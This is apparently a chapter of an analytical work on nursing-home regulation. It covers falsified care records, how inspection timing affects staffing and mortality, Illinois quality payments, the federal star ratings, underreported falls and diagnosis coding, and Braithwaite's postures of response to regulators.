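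Homes had little to lose by inventing such minutes, because a home caught doing so got the same deficiency as one that admitted it had not held the meeting. Inspectors could report serious falsification to a professional registration board, but they rarely did.

A nurse who ticks a box for a turn that never happened is committing fraud rather than ritualism, because the nurse has not followed the prescribed procedure. The toileting plans are a better example, because the home did write them. Some care plans were not available to the staff who gave the care. When a Chicago inspector asked what use they were, a nurse replied that they were there to show the inspectors. The inspectors later explained that many homes kept such documents away from care assistants in case the assistants wrote something that got the home into trouble.

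Money was another reason to falsify records. Beverly Enterprises, the largest American nursing-home company, paid $175 million to settle charges that it had falsified records between 1992 and 1998 to exaggerate the hours of care its residents received. Homes also had reason to manipulate measures that affected their payments or public ratings. But payment is a less likely motive for falsifying restraint charts, which probably mattered more to inspectors than to payers.

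Many care assistants had too much to do. Suppose an assistant looks after ten residents who each need turning every two hours, or 40 turns in an eight-hour shift. At five minutes each, the turns would take more than three hours, before any washing, feeding or toileting. An assistant who misses some can leave gaps in the chart for an inspector to find, or record turns that weren't done. Workloads differ between homes. Schnelle, Simmons and colleagues compared 21 Californian homes and found that staff in the six best-staffed ones had significantly fewer residents to care for.

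Understaffing probably explains much of the missing care, but the coloured pads suggest it doesn't explain all of it. Unless the homes hired more staff, employees who had been leaving residents tied up found time to release them. They may have taken that time from other residents or tasks. Some care assistants may also have stopped caring what the regulator wanted.

Staff also make honest mistakes. It is hard to judge how much of a meal someone has eaten, and staff who fill in charts at the end of a shift may misremember. But honest mistakes should sometimes make the care look worse than it was, and the errors in the turning records heavily favoured the home. Failures to release residents were not entirely random either. Schnelle, Simmons and Ory, in *Risk factors that predict staff failure to release nursing home residents*, found modest correlations between these failures and how aggressive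 or unpleasant staff thought a resident was (0.30 in size for verbal aggression and 0.25 for physical aggression).

Staff sometimes make the opposite error and give care without recording it. Owners told Braithwaite and colleagues that nurses would rather look after people than write about it, and that homes lost money as a result. Some owners hoped that handheld electronic devices would record this work. The toileting study gives the owners some support, since residents without a programme got about as much help as residents with one. But unrecorded care cannot explain a chart full of turns that nobody carried out. A device that beeps when a turn is due might help a care assistant who forgets, but it won't stop one willing to make a false entry.

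Hawes (1997) compared the records of residents from 1990, before a major federal reform took effect, with those of residents from 1993. The later medical records were substantially more accurate, and the care plans covered more. This is compatible with the later findings if staff had become better at recording a resident's condition but not at recording daily care. Most of the studies that compared records with observed care are more than twenty years old, so the percentages may have changed.

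### Plans of correction

When inspectors found a fault, the home mainly had to write another document, the plan of correction. Braithwaite and colleagues found that American homes accepted deficiencies without argument more than 90 per cent of the time, even when they thought the inspectors were wrong, as long as no sanction would follow. Writing a plan was easy, while arguing took effort and might annoy the inspectors.

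A typical plan promised a new written policy or a training session. Sometimes the home dismissed an employee it had already meant to dismiss. In Indiana, an inspector pointed out that a kitchen worker had left some food uncovered, and the owner fired him on the spot, before she had written anything down. She told the owner that the firing would not affect her report.

None of these measures has to address the cause of the problem. If residents have pressure sores because too few staff are on duty at night, a lecture on how to turn people will not help, but the home will still have a signed attendance sheet to show the next inspector. Braithwaite and colleagues saw the same problems return at later visits, as compliance repeatedly rose and fell.

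Federal policy made it harder for inspectors to address the causes of deficiencies. Under 1988 guidelines, inspectors were not to act as consultants or examine a home's policies to find the root cause of a deficiency. Officials worried that an inspector who had suggested a remedy could not easily punish the home if the remedy failed. According to a federal training test, the purpose of an exit conference did not include letting the home present its plan. Many inspectors still gave homes advice.

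The federal government treated the state agencies similarly. If federal auditors found that a state was not following inspection procedures, the state had to write its own plan of correction. Some of these plans promised training sessions for inspectors.

Tougher enforcement rules did not solve the problem. After some sanctions became mandatory in 1995, the average number of deficiencies inspectors wrote per home fell from 8.8 to 4.9 in two years. Following criticism from the Senate and others, the average returned to its earlier level by 2004. But the share of serious deficiencies kept falling, and Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that the increase consisted mostly of deficiencies that required only a plan of correction.

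### Preparing for inspection day

Staff also reacted to the inspection itself. As soon as they saw the inspectors in the car park, they hurried about with brooms, sponges and clean laundry, and they fixed many problems before the team reached them. Inspectors who saw a nurse treat a wound unhygienically knew that if they spoke up, every nurse who treated wounds would be careful for the next few days. If they kept quiet, they could gather evidence of a pattern, but residents might get infections in the meantime.

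Homes could also produce paperwork at short notice. In New South Wales in 1988, state inspectors visited a home on a Friday and warned the staff what federal inspectors would expect on the Monday. Over the weekend, they wrote care plans for 105 residents.

Cleaning a corridor for inspection day is a small deception compared with giving poor care for months beforehand. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) studied what American nursing homes do between inspections. Inspectors do not announce their visits, but homes can guess roughly when they will come. States must inspect each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. About 74 per cent of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one.

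The researchers used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019, and MDS assessments and Medicare death records from 2013 to 2019. Payroll hours and deaths are much harder to fake than a turning chart. They combined nine measures into an index of effort. Seven concerned staffing, such as nursing hours per resident, and the other two were the shares of residents free of physical restraints and of antipsychotic drugs. They then estimated an equation of this form:

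effort = effect of weeks since last inspection + home's usual level + effect of the calendar week + error

This compares a home mainly with itself at different points in the inspection cycle and accounts for anything that affected all homes in the same week, such as a holiday.

Effort jumped during the inspection and stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors might still return to check corrections. It was lowest in the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection became likely. When inspectors returned, staffing rose that day, and after the final return visit it fell below its earlier level. This pattern looks much like the roller coaster that Braithwaite and colleagues described, though staffing alone cannot show whether a home had fixed a particular deficiency.

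Gandhi and colleagues found that staffing rose once inspectors arrived but not in the days before, which suggests that nobody had tipped the homes off. They obtained the true starting dates of inspections through a freedom of information request. The public data give only the date an inspection ended, which makes the same increase look like advance preparation. Homes also did slightly worse when inspectors came earlier than usual, with about 0.1 extra deficiencies associated with an inspection ten weeks earlier.

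Patients' survival rose and fell with effort over the inspection cycle. An increase of one standard deviation in effort was associated with 5.4 per cent lower mortality, although effort varied by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation between inspections. The researchers found no sign that homes had healthier patients at some times than at others. If homes had responded to inspectors only in their paperwork, neither staffing nor deaths would have followed the cycle.

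Nearly all the effect on survival came from patients in their first 90 days in a home, many of whom were recovering from a hospital stay. Survival hardly changed for long-term residents. Gandhi and colleagues did find similar cycles in how well residents could manage daily activities and, more weakly, in pressure sores. But those measures come from the MDS, which the homes complete themselves, so they are weaker evidence than the data on deaths.

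### Less predictable visits

Gandhi and colleagues then built a model to estimate what would happen if inspections came at other times. In the model, a home decides each week how much effort to make, weighing the cost against the chance of an inspection. Its results depend partly on a stock of recent effort:

new stock = 0.75 × this week's effort + 0.25 × last week's stock

With these estimated weights, effort from two weeks earlier counts for only about 5 per cent of the stock, so a home gains little at inspection from extra work done months before. But sudden changes in staffing are expensive, so homes start to increase effort some time before an inspection is likely.

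The researchers compared four arrangements with having no inspections. In the table, "information" is the share of uncertainty about a home's quality that inspections remove in an average week.

| Arrangement | Lives saved per year | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same number of inspections, equally likely in any week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Same number, on a fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |
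| 25% more inspections, current pattern of timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |

Random timing would save about 92 more lives a year without any extra inspections. Homes respond strongly to a small risk of inspection, but each further increase in risk adds less effort, so spreading the risk over the year produces more total effort than concentrating it in a few months. Random timing would also yield slightly less information, because some homes would go a long time without a visit.

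These estimates come from simulations, and no state has tested the policy in a trial. They also leave out any benefit from correcting the faults that inspectors find, so inspections may save more lives than the table shows. A surprise visit would not by itself expose a false record, because an inspector who arrives in an unexpected week may still find every box on the turning chart ticked.

Completely unpredictable inspections would also conflict with the current rules, which limit the gap between inspections to 15 months. If a home had the same one-in-53 chance of inspection every week, about 29 per cent of gaps would exceed that limit. States could still vary the timing more within it. Gandhi and colleagues found that homes let their effort fall more slowly after an inspection where the gaps already vary more.

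## Illinois quality payments and the federal star ratings

Inspectors could penalise a home for bad care, but a home that exceeded the standards earned nothing extra. In the 1980s and 1990s, perhaps as many as 15 American states tried to change this by paying higher Medicaid rates to better homes. The best-known scheme was the Quality Incentives Program (QUIP), which Illinois ran from 1985 to 1992. The federal government later began publishing star ratings of nursing homes, partly so that families could choose good ones. Both systems depend on measurements that the homes can influence.

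### The Illinois programme

QUIP had six quality standards, and its highest rating was six stars. Each standard a home met earned it a bonus for every day of a resident's care that Medicaid covered, so a home with 60 Medicaid residents that met four standards collected 240 bonuses a day. In 1986, Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and the Ford Foundation gave the programme their top award for innovation in government.

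Geron (1991) evaluated QUIP with data from 809 homes. More than 90 per cent of eligible homes joined each year, and they became better at earning bonuses. By 1988, 27 per cent qualified for five or six of them. But Geron could not firmly establish that the measures were valid, or that homes meeting the standards gave better care.

Braithwaite and colleagues watched how homes met the standards. Homes could challenge a rating in court, so officials preferred things that inspectors could count. When attendance at activities affected the payment, staff pushed sleeping residents in wheelchairs into craft sessions or games. Another standard called for a homelike interior. It was meant to let residents make their rooms their own, for example by moving the furniture or bringing a pet, but pictures on the walls were easiest to count. Staff told the researchers that managers had ordered them to put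 up pictures before the inspectors came. Many of the pictures showed film stars and came from the same magazine. Some homes rented potted plants and returned them after the inspection.

A home had to achieve a certain number of care-plan goals every three months. One resident, whose goal was to go to Bible study once a week, told the researchers, "I usually go anyway." Managers corrected staff who set ambitious goals, because a resident might not reach them in time. If the home had already met its quota, managers put off new goals until the next quarter. The researchers thought this was the worst abuse, because a resident might wait a month or two for help that the staff had already decided to give.

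The home with the rat had written easy goals to satisfy an enforcement order, and QUIP paid homes for doing much the same. The researchers did not count how many homes behaved like this, so their observations cannot show whether the programme did more harm than good. They also heard that some homes had bribed their way to six stars, but they report this only as rumour.

Critics complained that the state schemes gave scarce money to the best homes instead of those with the worst problems. The state rule *Quality Incentive Program (QUIP) Payment Levels* sets out how Illinois closed QUIP in stages. From July 1991, the state froze payments at the level each home had qualified for on the first of that month, so better care no longer earned a home more money. Every nursing home, inside or outside the programme, also got 96 cents per resident per day. In February 1992 the state cut QUIP payments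 to 51.7 per cent of their previous level, and it ended them that July.

### The argument against rewards

QUIP was meant to imitate a market, in which better products earn more money. Braithwaite and colleagues argue that the real market for nursing-home care works badly. Someone who dislikes a brand of tea can normally buy another, but a nursing-home resident gets the tea, the nursing, the garden and the chaplain in one package. There may be no other home nearby, and moving may be dangerous for a frail person. Families also rarely find out whether a relative would have lived longer elsewhere. In one study they cite, homes with twice their state's average number of deficiencies had only a 2.9 per cent higher rate of residents transferring to other homes.

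Market ritualism means relying on competition between nursing homes even though residents can hardly use it. For example, after a study found inadequate staffing, the Bush administration proposed publishing each home's staffing level rather than setting new minimums, hoping that informed customers would push staffing up.

The authors give three main reasons why rewards suit regulation less well than markets. First, a company that cheats its customers may lose them to a competitor, and a cartel has to worry about new companies entering the market. But a nursing home usually faces only one regulator on any given issue. If it can outwit that regulator, nobody else will step in, and the regulator cannot simply stop paying for the residents' care.

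Their second reason is that people often push back when they feel that someone is trying to control them, which psychologists call reactance. Rewards can provoke this too, though less strongly than punishments. A home may accept a price customers are willing to pay but resent a bonus an official uses to steer it. Much of the research involved children and college students, so it is uncertain how well it applies to companies that own nursing homes. The authors also acknowledge that reactance cannot explain why rewards would be worse than punishments.

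Their argument relies on moral hazard, which arises when a policy protects people from the consequences of bad behaviour, or even pays them for it. Under responsive regulation, an inspector tries persuasion first and moves to sanctions if it fails. If the next step were a reward instead, a calculating home would ignore the persuasion and wait for the money. Offering the reward at the start would avoid this, but the government would pay for things that some homes would have done anyway. It would also have to audit for false claims and punish the homes that made them.

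The first argument is weaker than the authors suggest, because a home can also deceive a single regulator to avoid a fine. The homes that falsified turning charts had no bonus to gain. The argument is a reason to distrust any measure the regulated party can manipulate, whether a bonus or a punishment depends on it. The moral hazard argument doesn't fit QUIP very well either, since Illinois offered bonuses to all eligible homes from the start, not only to those that had resisted persuasion.

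Braithwaite and colleagues accept that rewards can work when results are easy to see and the recipients have little power. Their example is lower taxes on unleaded petrol. Drivers could not redesign their cars to exploit the tax, and the wrong fuel caused trouble in some engines. By contrast, an inspector can't see a pressure sore without removing the resident's clothing, and the nursing-home industry is a powerful lobby in many states.

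### Trials of payments and report cards

The best evidence for rewards comes from an experiment in San Diego. The researchers paired 36 nursing homes and randomly chose one from each pair to receive incentive payments. Fewer residents died in the incentive homes, and fewer went to hospital.

*Incentive regulation of nursing homes* (1992) analysed the results with a Markov model, which estimates the probability that a resident will move from one state of health to another. The paper found benefits for quality and cost. The incentive homes also admitted more people with severe disabilities, which counts against the worry that homes would earn their bonuses by choosing residents who were easy to care for.

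Braithwaite and colleagues object that the incentive homes received more money on average than the others, and may simply have used it to provide more care. The experiment could have tested this with a third group of homes that got the same extra money without conditions. It is still better evidence than the Illinois observations on whether payments can help residents, because it had a randomly chosen comparison group.

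Later schemes had mixed results. According to Provider's *Independent Review Sees ‘Missed Opportunity’ in CMS’ Pay-for-Performance Tests*, evaluators of a three-year federal trial in three states concluded that bonuses had not changed quality, and heard little to suggest that homes had done anything directly in response. Minnesota instead gave selected homes money in advance for evidence-based improvement projects. I Advance Senior Care's *Performance-based incentive program improves quality of care in SNFs* reports fewer falls and returns to hospital. Advance funding may have helped by letting homes pay for staff or equipment before results appeared, but the selected homes may also have been keener to improve than the rest.

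Information alone may have some effect. In a study that Braithwaite and colleagues describe, Castle (2003) gave 120 homes a report comparing their residents' outcomes with those of other homes. A year later, the homes that got the report had reduced their use of physical restraints by 5.7 per cent and of psychotropic drugs by 5 per cent, compared with 1,171 homes that didn't get one and after adjustment for residents' risks. Four other outcomes showed no significant difference. If the reports had no effect and all six outcomes were independent, the chance of two or more significant results at the usual 5 per cent level would be only about 3 per cent.

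Castle did not publish the reports, so the homes could not have been trying to attract customers. Managers may have cared how they compared with their peers, or worried what inspectors would think. Hospital report cards seem to work in a similar way. After New York published death rates for heart surgery, deaths within 30 days fell by 33 per cent, compared with 19 per cent nationally, although few patients or doctors used such figures to choose a hospital. But in Pennsylvania, which had a similar programme, about two-thirds of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on high-risk patients.

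### How much a home's rate can show

A report card based on accurate counts can still mislead, because most nursing homes are small. Suppose 5 of a home's 100 residents have pressure sores. If we treat each resident as an independent case, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the home's underlying rate runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. With the same care, the home might have a quite different number of sores among other residents or in another year.

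If many homes each had 100 residents and a true rate of exactly 5 per cent, about 12 per cent of the homes would have two sores or fewer by chance, and about 13 per cent would have eight or more. A league table would put the first group near the top and the second near the bottom, even though their care was the same.

A worse home can also look better by chance. If one home has a true rate of 5 per cent and another 7 per cent, the worse home will have fewer sores about 23 per cent of the time, and the two will tie another 10 per cent of the time. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many residents. Combining several quarters helps less than it seems to, because many of the same residents will appear in more than one quarter.

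Small numbers also make manipulation easy. A home with five sores could move from the middle of the imaginary table to the top eighth by leaving just three off its records.

The Swiss study *Assessing Nursing Homes Quality Indicators’ between-Provider Variability and Reliability* accounts for chance by calculating a 95 per cent interval around each home's result. It treats a home as significantly different from average only if that interval excludes the average for all homes.

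Rankings have problems besides chance. Phillips, Hawes and colleagues (2007), in *Where should Momma go*, point out that a home may be good at one thing and bad at another. In one study they cite, the MDS indicator for falls had an average correlation of only 0.06 with 24 other indicators, and seven of the correlations were negative. A single score therefore combines things that have little to do with each other. Residents' needs also differ. A bedridden resident needs good skin care, while an active resident with dementia may need safety and things to do.

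When researchers adjust for residents' risks, they may adjust too much, which can make a bad home look mediocre, or too little, which can make a good home look mediocre. Phillips and colleagues would rather adjust too little, since they think it is worse to send someone to a bad home than to give a decent one too little credit. They recommend naming only homes at the extremes. For a 2006 guide, they compared homes within each state on staffing, deficiencies and quality indicators, and looked for those that did very well or very badly on several of these over time. They were more confident in the guide's warnings than in its recommendations.

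### Choosing the right code

The code a home enters in the MDS can affect both payment and inspection. Braithwaite and colleagues found that homes had a financial incentive to record long-term residents as sicker, but some conditions attracted inspectors' attention. A pressure sore in a low-risk resident triggered a review, while one in a high-risk resident didn't. A home could avoid the review by recording the resident as high-risk or by playing down the sore. Many homes reported plenty of sores among high-risk residents and none among low-risk ones.

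Dehydration and faecal impaction, a severe form of constipation, also triggered reviews. Homes nationwide reported rates of 0.0 and 0.1 per cent, although the researchers had seen dehydrated residents. A senior official in Maryland said that homes never reported impaction unless the nurse completing the forms was new to the job. Homes assigned the forms to some of their best nurses, who then had less time for residents.

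### What goes into the federal stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for nursing-home standards, launched a public comparison website in 1998. According to *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*, it added the Five-Star system ten years later because the information had become more complex. A home gets one to five stars overall and for each of three parts:

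| Part | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health inspections | Deficiencies from regular inspections and complaint investigations | Homes can roughly predict regular inspections |
| Staffing | Daily payroll records | Hours worked do not show what staff did |
| Quality measures | MDS assessments and claims for payment sent to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people | Homes complete the MDS themselves |

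CMS starts a home's overall rating from its inspection stars. It adds a star for a top rating in staffing or quality measures and subtracts one for a bottom rating, within the limits of the scale. A home can therefore gain an overall star partly through its own assessments.

The staffing rating used to be easier to manipulate. Homes filled in a form covering the two weeks before an inspection, and nobody routinely checked it against payroll. In 2018 CMS began to base the rating on daily payroll records that homes submit every quarter, so a home can no longer look well staffed all year by bringing in extra people for two weeks. Gandhi and colleagues used these records to see staffing rise and fall between inspections.

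### Falls that homes did not report

Data on falls still came largely from the nursing homes' own reports. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the federal health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) checked those reports against hospital records. It identified Medicare patients hospitalized after a fall with major injury between July 2022 and June 2023, then looked for nursing-home discharge assessments dated within a day of admission. It counted a fall as unreported if the assessment did not mention a fall with major injury.

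Nursing homes failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 falls. For-profit homes did not report 45 per cent of falls, and government homes did not report 33 per cent. The unreported share was 64 per cent in Washington, DC, and 21 per cent in South Dakota.

HHS OIG did not investigate why homes left falls out, and some omissions may have been innocent. Staff may not know how badly a resident is hurt when the ambulance leaves, although CMS expects them to correct the assessment when they find out. The overall figure overstates the problem for the measure used in the star ratings, which covers only long-stay residents. Homes left out 27 per cent of falls among residents who had stayed more than 100 days, compared with 54 per cent among the rest.

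According to the public website, 3.4 per cent of long-stay residents had a fall with major injury. If homes missed 27 per cent of all such falls, the true figure would be about 4.7 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the published measure also includes falls that did not lead to a hospital stay paid for by Medicare.

Homes with the lowest published fall rates failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital data, while those with the highest rates failed to report about one-third. One five-star home in New York reported only 3 of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was 1.3 per cent, well below the national average. Five-star homes did not report 45 per cent of falls and one-star homes did not report 43 per cent, so a family could not use the stars to find a home that reported honestly.

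HHS OIG concludes that low published rates probably reflect missing reports rather than safer homes. Missing reports almost certainly contribute, since each one lowers the rate. But HHS OIG calculated the share of falls that each group of homes failed to report, not the number of falls per resident, which is needed to tell whether homes with low rates were also safer. Some may have been both safer and worse at reporting.

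### Diagnoses that removed residents from the count

Homes can also improve a measure by changing which residents it counts. Antipsychotic drugs can quieten agitated or aggressive people with dementia, and regulators have worried for decades that homes overuse them. In 2012, CMS began a national campaign against this overuse and started to publish each home's use of the drugs. According to *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, CMS added the measure to the star ratings in 2015.

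The measure left out residents with schizophrenia because antipsychotics are a standard treatment for it. Suppose a home has 100 residents, of whom 20 take antipsychotics, and 2 of those 20 have schizophrenia. Its rate is 18 out of 98, or 18.4 per cent. If the home records schizophrenia for five more of the residents taking the drugs, its rate falls to 13 out of 93, or 14 per cent, with no change in prescribing.

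HHS OIG had found in 2021 that almost a third of the residents recorded by their homes as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claim for any service related to the diagnosis. A missing claim does not prove that a diagnosis is false, but schizophrenia rarely begins in old age, and a person who has had it for decades would normally have needed treatment. In 2023 CMS began auditing homes' schizophrenia records, and a home that fails drops to one star for quality measures for six months.

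### The rules in 2026

CMS accepted both of HHS OIG's recommendations on falls, to make the MDS data more accurate and to consider similar changes to other measures. It has set up a programme to check MDS entries against medical records in selected homes, starting with measures that affect Medicare payments and with data from October 2024. This is more thorough than an ordinary inspection, in which inspectors check a sample of residents' assessments along with everything else. But the home also writes the medical records, and they may contain the same omissions.

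Hospitals file their own claims, so the claims can be used to check the falls that nursing homes report. In 2025 an expert panel split evenly between two ways of using them. One would correct the reported severity when a home had recorded little or no injury from a fall but the hospital had recorded a major injury. The other would also add falls that appeared only in the claims, which would catch homes that had not reported a fall at all. LTCCC (2026), a consumer group, reports that CMS issued a specification in November 2025 that adds claims data to the measure. HHS OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027.

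### Telling better care from better coding

Researchers can use the same hospital data to work out whether a better score reflects better care. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* used hospital stays for falls and pressure sores from 2011 to 2017 to calculate two figures for each home:

reporting rate = hospital stays whose cause the home recorded in the MDS ÷ all such hospital stays

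hospital rate = 100 × such hospital stays ÷ long-stay residents with traditional Medicare

If a home's published fall rate improves while its hospital rate stays the same and its reporting rate drops, the improvement probably comes from coding. Residents are probably safer if the hospital rate drops and reporting stays steady. The researchers combined seven years of data for each home, which helps because these events are rare. They counted a home's rate of hospital stays for pressure sores as high if it was above 0.51 per 100 residents.

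This method misses injuries that the home treats itself, and it can mislead when one home sends people to hospital more readily than another. Deaths and payroll hours avoid some of these problems, which is why the San Diego results and the study of inspection timing are more convincing than a rise in MDS scores.

The antipsychotic campaign probably changed care to some extent. In the five years after it began, potentially inappropriate use among long-term residents fell by 33 per cent. But the campaign included training and tougher enforcement as well as publicity, so the fall cannot be attributed to the ratings alone, and some of it may have come from missing reports and added diagnoses. A stricter test would count everyone prescribed the drugs, whatever diagnosis the home had given them.

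By 2022, Illinois was again paying homes for quality, this time on the basis of stars. Illinois Department of HealthCare and Family Services' *Quality Incentive Payment Program Calculation Example* divides $17.5 million among homes every quarter:

home's payment = $17.5 million × (star weight × Medicaid days) ÷ (total of star weight × Medicaid days for all homes)

State law sets a payment weight for each star rating, so officials no longer have to count pictures on walls. The total paid out is fixed, however, so a home that gains a star takes money from the others, and a home that codes its data honestly can lose income when its competitors don't. The formula may also revive the old complaint about QUIP, since a home with few stars gets less money per resident to improve with.

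## The Australian survey behind the types of response to regulation

Fines and quality payments rest on the assumption that managers compare the cost of following a rule with the cost of breaking it. In 1984 the American scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz argued that only some companies behave this way, while others break rules because they object to them or are too badly run to follow them. The nursing-home researchers tested this idea in Australia and found that neither inspectors nor directors of nursing thought in these terms. They instead developed a list of motivational postures, the beliefs and attitudes that make up a regulated person's stance towards a regulator.

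### Kagan and Scholz's three types

| Type | Why the company breaks the rule | How the regulator should act |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Breaking it pays | Like a police officer, with penalties big enough to make it stop paying |
| Political citizen | Its managers think the rule is unreasonable | Like a politician, who tries to persuade but may also change the rule |
| Organisational incompetent | Its managers don't know the rule or can't organise the work | Like a consultant, who teaches them how to comply |

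In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009), Valerie Braithwaite credits Kagan and Scholz with showing why regulating by the book has limited success. An inspector who works by the book spots a breach, looks it up in the manual and applies the listed penalty. But a fine doesn't teach an incompetent manager to run a home, and it is unlikely to win over someone who objects to the rule on principle.

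The researchers put questions based on the three types into the project's questionnaires. Inspectors placed homes along a single line from "bad apple" to "good apple". If they had recognised the types, they would have described some homes as greedy but competent and others as honest but hopeless, but they put profit-seeking and incompetent homes together at the bad end. They put the political citizens at the good end and considered them conscientious even when the home had failed a standard.

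Inspectors also chose their response according to whether they thought they were dealing with a good apple or a bad apple. They might use education, persuasion or threats with a bad apple, whatever the cause of the problem. They expected a good apple to fix problems with little intervention, and were willing to make exceptions or allow extra time.

This result is about how inspectors judged homes, so greed and incompetence may still be different problems. An inspector who finds a neglected resident can't easily tell whether the owner has been saving money on staff or the director of nursing has organised the staff badly. Kagan and Scholz's advice could be sound even if inspectors rarely have the information needed to follow it.

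### Four postures from the directors' answers

The researchers next looked at what directors of nursing had said about the inspections, their own aims and those of the inspectors. Valerie Braithwaite and her colleagues used factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to go together, and published the results in 1994.

Suppose a questionnaire includes the statements "The inspectors push us around" and "The inspectors never forget a mistake". Directors who agree with one will probably agree with the other. Factor analysis treats this as a sign of an underlying attitude, called a factor, that influences both answers:

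answer = loading × factor + everything else

The loading shows how closely the answer follows the factor. If the two statements have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, and everything is standardized, the answers should correlate at about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A statement that depends only on an unrelated attitude should have a correlation near zero with both. The analysis starts with the correlations and estimates the loadings from them. The researchers then read the statements with the highest loadings and name the factor.

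Factor analysis of this kind groups statements rather than people, so every director gets a score on every factor and can score high on several. It cannot detect an attitude that none of the statements covers, and the researchers have to judge how many factors to keep.

The researchers kept four types of response to regulation. Directors who scored high on "accommodation" had built the standards into their own management plans and tried to improve on them. Those who scored high on "capture" did what the inspectors asked to please them and avoid trouble, without thinking much about the purpose. Resistant directors saw the inspectors as oppressive and unforgiving opponents. Disengaged directors no longer cared what the inspectors thought. Accommodation and capture were more common than resistance and disengagement.

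Braithwaite later renamed accommodation "commitment" and capture "capitulation". The new names matched those of Doreen McBarnet, a legal scholar who distinguished committed, capitulative and creative compliance. "Capture" had been confusing, because writers on regulation normally use it for an agency that has come to serve the industry it polices, whereas here the inspectors had captured the homes. Renaming accommodation lost some of its meaning, because the term had explicitly covered homes that found new ways of doing things as well as those that conformed to the government's standards.

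Valerie Braithwaite also examined whether the postures reflected disagreement about the goals of regulation or a poor relationship with the inspectors. She found that directors' views of the goals and their relationship with inspectors both played a part in all four postures. Resistant directors felt that inspectors distrusted them and left them out of consultations, and they questioned the inspectors' competence, but they didn't reject the broad aims of care. Disengaged directors rejected broader aims, including those of nursing as a profession, and had little trust in the inspectors. Committed directors respected the inspectors and cared about professional excellence. Capitulating directors also got on well with the inspectors, but they accepted the goals only superficially and might abandon them if provoked.

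### Game-playing and the height of the bar

The fifth posture, game-playing, came from Valerie Braithwaite's later research on taxation. In describing the original four, she had assumed that everybody knew the rules and the penalties. But tax law is so complicated and unclear that a taxpayer with a clever adviser can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. People who do this know the law better than most citizens and expect to win.

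Braithwaite and colleagues found the same attitude in American nursing homes, where long rulebooks and payment formulas could be exploited in similar ways. They describe the strategic coding of residents in the MDS as classic game-playing, and the nurse who did the coding as the home's game-playing specialist. A home could not do this too crudely, because an energetic inspector would recognise it as fraud.

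The book compares the five postures using an analogy in which a regulator asks a nursing home to jump over a bar. A committed manager jumps as high as possible. A manager who has capitulated jumps just high enough to clear it. The resister objects that the regulator has no right to ask, and points out where the bar should be to benefit residents. The disengaged manager wonders what the regulator will think of next, and asks for a drink. The game-player has legal advice that the bar is half a metre lower than it looks and that nobody has to jump for another year or so, by which time the home may have changed its licence so that the rule doesn't apply.

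The comparison also suggests why compliance in many American homes kept rising and falling. Managers who have capitulated stop trying to improve once they meet the standard, and start again when an inspector returns and says they are falling short. Committed managers keep trying between visits because they think the effort is worthwhile.

The researchers thought capitulation was the most common posture among American managers. These managers were willing to meet a standard as long as other homes had to meet it too and the government covered the cost. When they thought a demand was unfair, they combined capitulation with some resistance.

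### How the short version relates to the five postures

A shorter list of commitment, resistance and ritualism is easier to remember. It corresponds to the five postures and to Merton's classification of how people accept or reject goals and means, though only loosely in places.

| Posture | Nearest of Merton's adaptations | Place in the short version |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Conformity, sometimes innovation | Commitment |
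| Capitulation | Ritualism | Ritualism |
| Game-playing | Ritualism, but with winning as a new goal | Ritualism |
| Resistance | No close match | Resistance |
| Disengagement | Retreatism | Left out |

Valerie Braithwaite links capitulation to Merton's ritualism and disengagement to his retreatism. Resistance is harder to place, because Merton's rebel replaces both the goals and the means, while resistant directors generally shared the aims of care and objected to how the inspectors worked. If anything, they resembled Merton's innovators, who accept the goals but not the means, except that they argued with the inspectors instead of quietly finding another way.

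The short version leaves out disengagement, which had the worst record. It also combines two rather different postures under ritualism. Braithwaite and colleagues call capitulation the "heartland" of ritualism in nursing-home regulation and game-playing its "cutting edge". Managers in both postures behave the same way, satisfying the wording of the rule without serving its purpose.

Researchers grouped the postures differently when they looked at attitudes to authority instead. In *The Theoretical Base for the ATO Compliance Model*, Braithwaite and Job describe two dimensions in taxpayers' attitudes. One runs from cooperation and capitulation to resistance. People anywhere along it accept that the tax office has authority, even if they dislike how officials use it. The other, which they call dissociation, combines game-playing with disengagement. People high on it treat the authority as having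 no real claim on them.

The difference between capitulation and game-playing affects what a regulator should do about ritualism. A manager who has capitulated cares what the inspector thinks, so an inspector who keeps asking how residents are doing may get that manager to think about it too. A game-player is more likely to treat the question as another move in the game. Anyone who finds that a company has followed a rule to no purpose still needs to find out whether the company has capitulated or is playing games, and the paperwork may look the same in both cases.

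### Which postures went with compliance

The 1994 study compared the directors' postures with the inspectors' ratings of their nursing homes. Commitment and capitulation were associated with better compliance, and resistance and disengagement with worse. Valerie Braithwaite reports the direction of these associations but not their size. Commitment did not guarantee a good rating, since even a director with high standards can have a disaster in a complex organisation.

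Capitulation can be a form of ritualism and still go with good compliance, because the ratings measured whether homes met the standards, which is what a director who has capitulated tries to do. Such homes may do no more than the standards require, and a compliance score cannot show that. The Australian standards also required results that residents could feel, such as privacy and a homelike environment, so a director who did only what the inspectors wanted would still have to provide some of these. The same attitude could do less for residents in a system where inspectors mainly check files.

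The directors' postures were also correlated with the inspectors' behavior. Inspectors were more likely to think a home needed intervention if its director was resistant or disengaged, and those directors were more likely to see the inspectors as coercive and intrusive.

These associations again don't show which factor caused the other. Resistance was more common among directors who disagreed with the outcome of their inspection, so a bad report may have caused some of the resentment.

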